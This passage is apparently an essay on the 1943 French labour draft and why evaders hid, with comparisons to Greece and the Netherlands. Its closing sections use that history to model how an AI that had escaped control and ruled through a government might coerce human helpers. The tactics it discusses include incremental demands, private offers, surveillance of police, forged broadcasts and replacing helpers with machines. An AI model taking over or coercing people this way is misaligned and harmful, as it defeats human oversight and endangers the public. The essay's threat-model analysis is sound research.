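In France the trains of early March were full, and crowds at the stations could delay them by only a few hours. Neither the war news nor the threat of a draft can explain the difference from Greece, because both were present in both countries. Greek civil servants were striking against the mobilisation, whereas French officials were mostly carrying it out. EAM could also bring a whole city out in protest. And Germany had less to lose by giving way in Greece, since France was Sauckel's main source of skilled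 workers, while German officials already saw Greek workers as weak from hunger and a possible source of disease.

The anger in Athens was mainly, though not only, about being sent away to work, which supports the draft explanation. Hospital staff also struck over food, and Italian reports claimed that one church service ended with shouts of "Long live the Red Army".

Greece is also the best reason to doubt that rural armed resistance needed a labour draft. EAM's guerrilla army, ELAS, was already fighting in the mountains in 1942 and grew to tens of thousands of men, although the Germans never carried out the mobilisation. Greece had suffered a famine and had large mountain areas that the occupiers barely controlled, so France might not have produced such an army without the STO. But the Greek case makes Spina's claim hard to extend beyond France.

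### The Netherlands, where many hid and few formed bands

On 29 April 1943 the Germans announced that Dutch soldiers who had fought in 1940 must report for work in Germany. Workers at the Stork engineering works in Hengelo walked out the same day, and the strike spread across the country. On 8 May the Germans announced labour service for all men aged 18 to 35. They expected 170,000 men to register, but only 54,000 (32 per cent) did, according to Anne Frank House's *Mandatory registration for forced labour*.

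Most French men were still registering in February. The Dutch refused on a large scale in May, when the Axis armies in Tunisia were days from surrender and the weather was turning warm. This fits the idea that something common to both countries changed that spring, whether the war news or the season. But the Dutch had also just held a national strike, and their orders came from a German commissioner rather than a government of their own.

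Expecting an Allied victory did not protect men from being taken by force. The Germans widened the age range to 17 to 40, arrested men in the streets, and put about a quarter of a million Dutch men to work. They arrested 52,000 men in Rotterdam on 10 and 11 November 1944, when the Allies had already freed part of the Netherlands and hardly anyone in the city could still have thought that Germany would win. Soldiers pulled men out of their houses, so these men were not choosing between going and hiding.

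*People in hiding (in numbers)*, from the Dutch institute NIOD, estimates that over 350,000 people went into hiding in the Netherlands. About 25,000 of them were Jews, and others were also hiding for reasons besides the labour draft. The organised resistance was much smaller, at about 25,000 people before September 1944, according to the historian Loe de Jong's figure in NIOD's *Resistance (in numbers)*. That figure leaves out people who sheltered others privately. Even if all 25,000 resisters had been in hiding, they would have made up only about 7 per cent of those who hid. In France, Spina estimates that 16 to 20 per cent of evaders joined a maquis.

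The two countries differed even more in their armed bands. The main Dutch network of armed squads had about 750 members in the summer of 1944, when the French maquis had about 100,000. France's population, nearly five times as large, explains only a small part of this gap. The Netherlands is flat and crowded, with few places where sixty men could camp unseen. Dutch resisters put much of their effort into forging papers, stealing ration cards and finding families who would take people in.

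The Dutch had the same war news as the French and a similar draft, and many of them hid, but few formed armed bands. A draft and the hope of victory could lead men to hide on farms and in attics, but forming a maquis also required hills or forests, and leaders who wanted to set up camps.

The two explanations are as hard to separate in the Netherlands as in France. NIOD describes 1943 as the year when defeats in Russia and North Africa showed that Germany would not win, much of the male population faced the labour draft, and the resistance grew enormously. An effect of approaching victory is easier to see in late 1944. By the liberation, about 60,000 people in the northern Netherlands had joined the official Domestic Armed Forces. Many had done no illegal work before, and they resemble the French recruits who came forward when they could expect to fight within months.

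### Patriotism and self-interest

Marcot argues that an evader's patriotism cannot be separated from his wish to stay at home, which complicates any answer. He asks what "weigher of souls" could judge whether a man who claimed a patriotic motive was sincere, and he doubts that the man himself could say. Paul, the fitter from Besançon, might have hated the occupation, feared the bombs, missed his mother's cooking and heard good news from Tunisia. All four would have been reasons to go to his uncle's farm. If an interviewer had asked him in 1960 why he went, he would probably have mentioned his hatred of the occupation.

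This seems right about Paul. But historians can still compare groups that differed in whether they were called up, without knowing any individual's motives. Men and women of 21 could be equally patriotic and hear the same broadcasts, but only the men received a summons. If more of the men then went into hiding, the cause was either the summons or some other difference between the two groups. The comparison gives an estimate of how many fewer people would have acted without the draft, which is the question here.

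These comparisons are reliable only to the extent that the groups were otherwise alike. The Resistance asked different things of women and men, the Jura and the Doubs had different factories, and Greece differed from France in most respects.

Patriotism also probably doesn't explain what changed in 1943, since it was already widespread. In *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro argue that domestic political rivalries and the international situation kept nationalism in occupied France from turning into wholesale resistance. A patriot in 1941 could sincerely support Pétain. On this view, the draft and the course of the war are both possible explanations for why the same feeling led to different behaviour two years later.

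Obeying a summons also did not mean that a man was unwilling to fight. Spina notes that a few hundred French conscripts joined partisans in Slovakia, Norway, Poland and Slovenia after the STO sent them abroad. Some had presumably boarded the train in 1943 because they had nowhere to hide.

### Statistical studies

A limited search found no statistical study that measures how much the draft increased resistance in France. The closest, *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule* (Ferwerda and Miller, 2014), asks whether occupiers face less resistance when local people govern. It compares French municipalities on either side of the demarcation line, arguing that the line's exact position was locally arbitrary. Nearby villages should therefore be much alike, so a sudden jump in resistance at the line would be due to who governed them. This comparison, a regression discontinuity design,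 cannot isolate the effect of the STO because the law of February 1943 applied on both sides.

A second study, Stapper (2024), applied the same method to a labour draft but did not cover resistance. It compared Dutch men born just before and just after 1 January 1922, whose chances of being conscripted for work in Germany differed. In the 1971 Dutch census, the conscripted men had less education, lower incomes and less chance of having a job. Those who had faced harsher conditions in Germany were also less likely to be in the labour force. Men who feared being sent to Germany in 1943 could not have known this, but it suggests that the harm from conscription lasted beyond their months away.

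Historians could use Stapper's method on the French draft. The law of February 1943 covered men born up to 31 December 1922. A man born in early January 1923 was almost the same age as one born in late December 1922, had been to the same schools and had heard the same news from Stalingrad and Sicily, but Vichy did not call him up that spring. If lists of maquisards contain many more men born in December 1922 than in January 1923, the draft was responsible for most of the difference. If the numbers are about equal, youth or the war news would better explain why they joined.

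The lists exist for at least some camps, such as C3 in the Vercors, but a single camp of forty men is far too small for this comparison. A historian would need thousands of birth dates, perhaps from state files on applicants for veterans' or Resistance cards. The comparison would probably understate the effect of the draft, because men born in 1923 also registered and had good reason to expect their turn. It would also leave out the farmers, who could shelter men regardless of their month of birth.

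## Would an AI that kept raising its demands lose its human helpers in the same way?

An AI that kept raising its demands would probably lose its human helpers in the same way for as long as it needed people to work for it and enforce its orders, but probably not once it could do without them. Even the first claim is uncertain, because the French largely met Germany's demands for most of a year.

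The conjecture is that people who go along with a powerful AI because it looks likely to win would stop helping it sooner over what it asks of them than over signs that it is weakening. Suppose an AI has escaped its developers' control and runs much of a country through the existing government. Claire, who manages the control room of an electricity company, expects it to win, so she keeps its data centres supplied with power. In March it asks her for the names of technicians who have been working slowly. In May she hears that other countries have destroyed a third of its computers. In July it orders her to spend two years at a guarded power station far from her children. If the conjecture is right, most people like Claire would stop helping in March or July rather than May.

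A limited web search found no published work that applies the French labour draft to AI. An essay on historical analogies, *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, compares a future superintelligence with the British settlers who seized land in Australia and treated Aboriginal values as negligible. In that analogy people are the AI's victims, so it is of little use for judging how its human helpers would behave.

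The French case suggests the conjecture because the draft probably did more than the expected Allied victory to drive young men into hiding in 1943. But most of those men had never helped Germany out of a belief that it would win. Pierre Laval had, so he is a closer match for Claire. He refused Sauckel's demand for 500,000 workers in August 1943, but was still in office and bargaining with him the following March. The draft is better evidence of how a population stops complying than of how committed collaborators change sides.

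### Why a threat needs a promise

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Art of Commitment* that a threat works only if it comes with a believable assurance. A man told "one more step and I shoot" will stop only if he thinks that stopping will save him. Schelling makes the same point about pain in general in *The Diplomacy of Violence*. The pain has to depend on what the victim does, or he has no choice to make.

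An assurance that complying will bring safety is harder to give when the threat is meant to make somebody act. If a gunman wants a man to stay where he is, the man learns with each quiet hour that staying put is safe. If the gunman wants him to move back a mile, he must also convince the man that he will not then demand a second mile. Schelling thought this was hard to show in advance without a long record of keeping one's word. Sauckel made three demands for French workers between May 1942 and April 1943, and German officials had broken promises to men who had already gone.

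An AI might have an even harder time building such a record. It could retrain or replace itself, and Claire could not be sure that the system giving her an order in July would keep the promises an earlier version had made in March.

In *Goliath's Curse*, the political scientist Todd Sechser (2010) asked why strong states' threats against much weaker ones so often fail. He argued that weaker states have reason to resist because giving in would earn them a reputation for yielding. A strong state can make up for this by demanding less or offering something in return, but its strength makes it more likely to underestimate how much that reputation matters to the weaker state. Finland, for example, rejected Soviet demands in 1939. In a later study of more than 200 threats, *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, Sechser (2018) found that states give in more readily when they do not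 expect further challenges.

Reputation matters less to one person among millions. André, the bank clerk, could not have deterred Sauckel by being stubborn. The argument Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro make in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) fits him better. They think a target resists when it expects intolerable demands whether or not it gives in. Power therefore makes a threat more believable but a promise of restraint less so.

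They tested this on 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers. Some read that China was the stronger military power in the region, and others that the United States was. Some also read that China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam over other islands, and the rest read that it had since demanded more from Vietnam. Those who read that China had kept its deal were about 13 per cent less willing to resist. Those who read that China was stronger were also less willing, because its strength made its threats more believable, and this outweighed the doubt it cast on its promises.

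This survey comes closest to comparing the conjecture's two causes, since it varies both how strong the challenger is and whether it is likely to ask for more. A record of restraint lowered respondents' willingness to resist by about a quarter of a point on a four-point scale, and military superiority lowered it by about a fifth of a point. The difference between the two effects is too small to mean anything, so the survey doesn't support the conjecture on the point that matters most. But the respondents were advising on distant islands and had nothing personal to lose. Somebody could cheaply run a similar survey with an AI in place of China and a job like Claire's in place of the islands.

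*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025), a book on efforts to stop states getting nuclear weapons, reports that stronger states get what they demand only 36 per cent of the time. Sauckel got 92 per cent of the workers he demanded from France by the summer of 1943. France had been defeated and its own officials delivered the men, so figures for independent states probably understate how often an AI that already controlled a government would get its way.

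The book also explains that people might refuse a small request for fear of revealing something that the coercer can use to ask for more, as André did when he registered at his town hall and gave Vichy the address for his summons. The coercer can reduce this fear by showing how much it already knows. In 2003 the United States and Britain shared with Libya their intelligence on the black market that had supplied its nuclear programme, and Libya gave the programme up. Eight years later American and British aircraft helped to overthrow its leader, Muammar Qaddafi. An AI that had read all Claire's messages could reassure her by showing her what it knew, whatever it planned to do later.

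The size of the present demand may also matter more than fear of the next one. *Coercion, Survival, and War* points out that policymakers sometimes ask for too much. André had reason enough to hide even if he thought only about his own train. The French evidence doesn't show which motive mattered more, because by the time many people refused, the demand was both very large and one of a series.

### Would the AI need people?

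Germany depended on French workers, which gave the workers some bargaining power. The strikers at Peugeot won a promise from the sub-prefect that there would be no more raids, because the Germans wanted what the plant made. If machines could have done the strikers' work, he would have had much less reason to promise anything.

Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" in 2025 for a slow loss of human control, as opposed to a sudden seizure of power by an AI. They worry partly that power may stop depending on human work. If that happened, Claire could still leave, but the AI would lose nothing when she did.

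*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, observes that they assume, sometimes without saying so, that AI keeps advancing without interruption. The French case gives one reason to question this. An AI that still relied on people to build its chips and repair its power lines could be stopped, or at least slowed, if enough of them walked out before it had replacements. The conjecture matters most while AI still depends on people, and nobody knows how long that would last.

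An AI that understood this would put off its harshest demands until it no longer needed anyone. Sauckel could not wait, because the army needed men from the German armaments factories at once. An AI might be in a hurry too if governments were trying to shut it down or a rival AI was catching up. But then its demands would grow because it was in trouble, as Germany's did after its losses in Russia. Claire would hear bad news about the AI in the same weeks that it gave her worse orders, and it would be very hard to tell which made her leave.

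The AI's demands would probably also be less painful than the STO, because it would mostly need people to stay in the jobs they already had, at power stations, ports and factories. That looks more like working in a protected factory than being sent to Germany, and many evaders came out of hiding to take protected jobs. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the conjecture would hold for most of an AI's helpers.

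### Orders by name, hiding places and lenient police

The STO summons gave a man's name and the date of his train, so he could no longer hope that the demand would fall on somebody else. An AI with access to government records could name people far more precisely than Vichy did, but it could also avoid naming anyone by paying for labour instead. Germany found some paid volunteers in France. An AI with money could hire through ordinary companies without its workers knowing whom they served, and they would not leave over demands they did not know it was making.

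An AI could also make each person a different offer. The October 1942 strikes began among men who worked side by side and faced the same lists, and people approached separately would have less of a common grievance. That would work only while the offers stayed private. The French were quick to resent exemptions that their neighbours had and they did not.

Whether Claire would need somewhere to hide depends on how much the AI controlled. If it ran only her company, she could resign and go home. If it also ran the police, she would need a household that could feed her without leaving a record, as the evaders did. Most French evaders found this on farms, but remote hills are not essential, since many Dutch people hid in a flat and crowded country. Someone hiding from an AI would have to avoid phones, cameras and electronic payments, and so would everyone who fed her. The AI's records would also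 be harder to destroy, because it could keep copies in many places, whereas French resisters could burn an office's registration cards in one raid.

The prefect of the Doubs could not prove that his gendarmes were being lenient. An AI could prove it the same afternoon by comparing a gendarme's report of a search with the position of his phone. But that would not provide it with better gendarmes. The Germans kept French police they did not trust because they had nobody else to maintain order.

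An AI might be able to replace the human helpers it lost with machines. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson and colleagues worry that AI could be used to replace people who might refuse orders. The gendarme Prud'homme chose to help the Sussac family, but a machine doing his job would have had no reason to unless somebody had built it to. Losing such people would have hurt the evaders more than better surveillance, since their helpers in uniform gave them both warnings and time.

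### Someone else to obey

French evaders could tell themselves that they were obeying de Gaulle or the Resistance instead of Vichy. At first, an AI would face stronger rivals than de Gaulle, because elected governments with armies and courts would still exist. The harder case is an AI that works through one of those governments, as Germany worked through Vichy, because people would have to decide which authority was real with less help than the French had from the BBC. The Resistance forged one issue of a Lyon newspaper, but an AI could forge its opponents' broadcasts every day and keep news of strikes in one city from reaching the next.

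The Allied armies also mattered, because a man who hid in July 1943 expected them to come, though he was often wrong about when. In the invented example of André, a man hides only if he expects a short enough wait. If nobody were coming to defeat the AI, André would have no date to wait for and would go to work for it unless its demands became far worse. The conjecture may therefore hold only where people have some hope that the AI will lose. With that hope, they might leave without any fresh bad news about it.

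### Small steps through a familiar state

The French case also supports nearly the opposite conclusion. Germany got almost all the workers it asked for until the end of March 1943. It expanded its demands in steps, from volunteers to factory workers to whole age groups. Calling up the young took some of the pressure off fathers working in the factories.

Schelling compares this sort of advance to a driver who creeps up to a car blocking his way and nudges its bumper. If the other driver gives way, the first driver keeps going, and if not, he has lost very little. Schelling presents such "salami tactics" as a way around the difficulties of forcing somebody to act, so his theory does not predict that growing demands must fail.

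It also mattered that the orders came from French offices. In Greece and the Netherlands, where the Germans issued the labour orders themselves, people refused sooner and more widely. An AI that followed the French pattern would leave Claire's employer in place and send its requests through her usual manager.

Raising demands in small steps stopped working in France once the demands reached the farming families who could hide men. A careful AI might see such a limit coming, though if Sechser is right, a very strong one could misjudge it. But by August 1943 more than 600,000 French workers had already been forced to go to Germany. An AI that needed people for only a year or two, while it built machines to replace them, could lose its helpers as quickly as Germany did and still get what it wanted from them.
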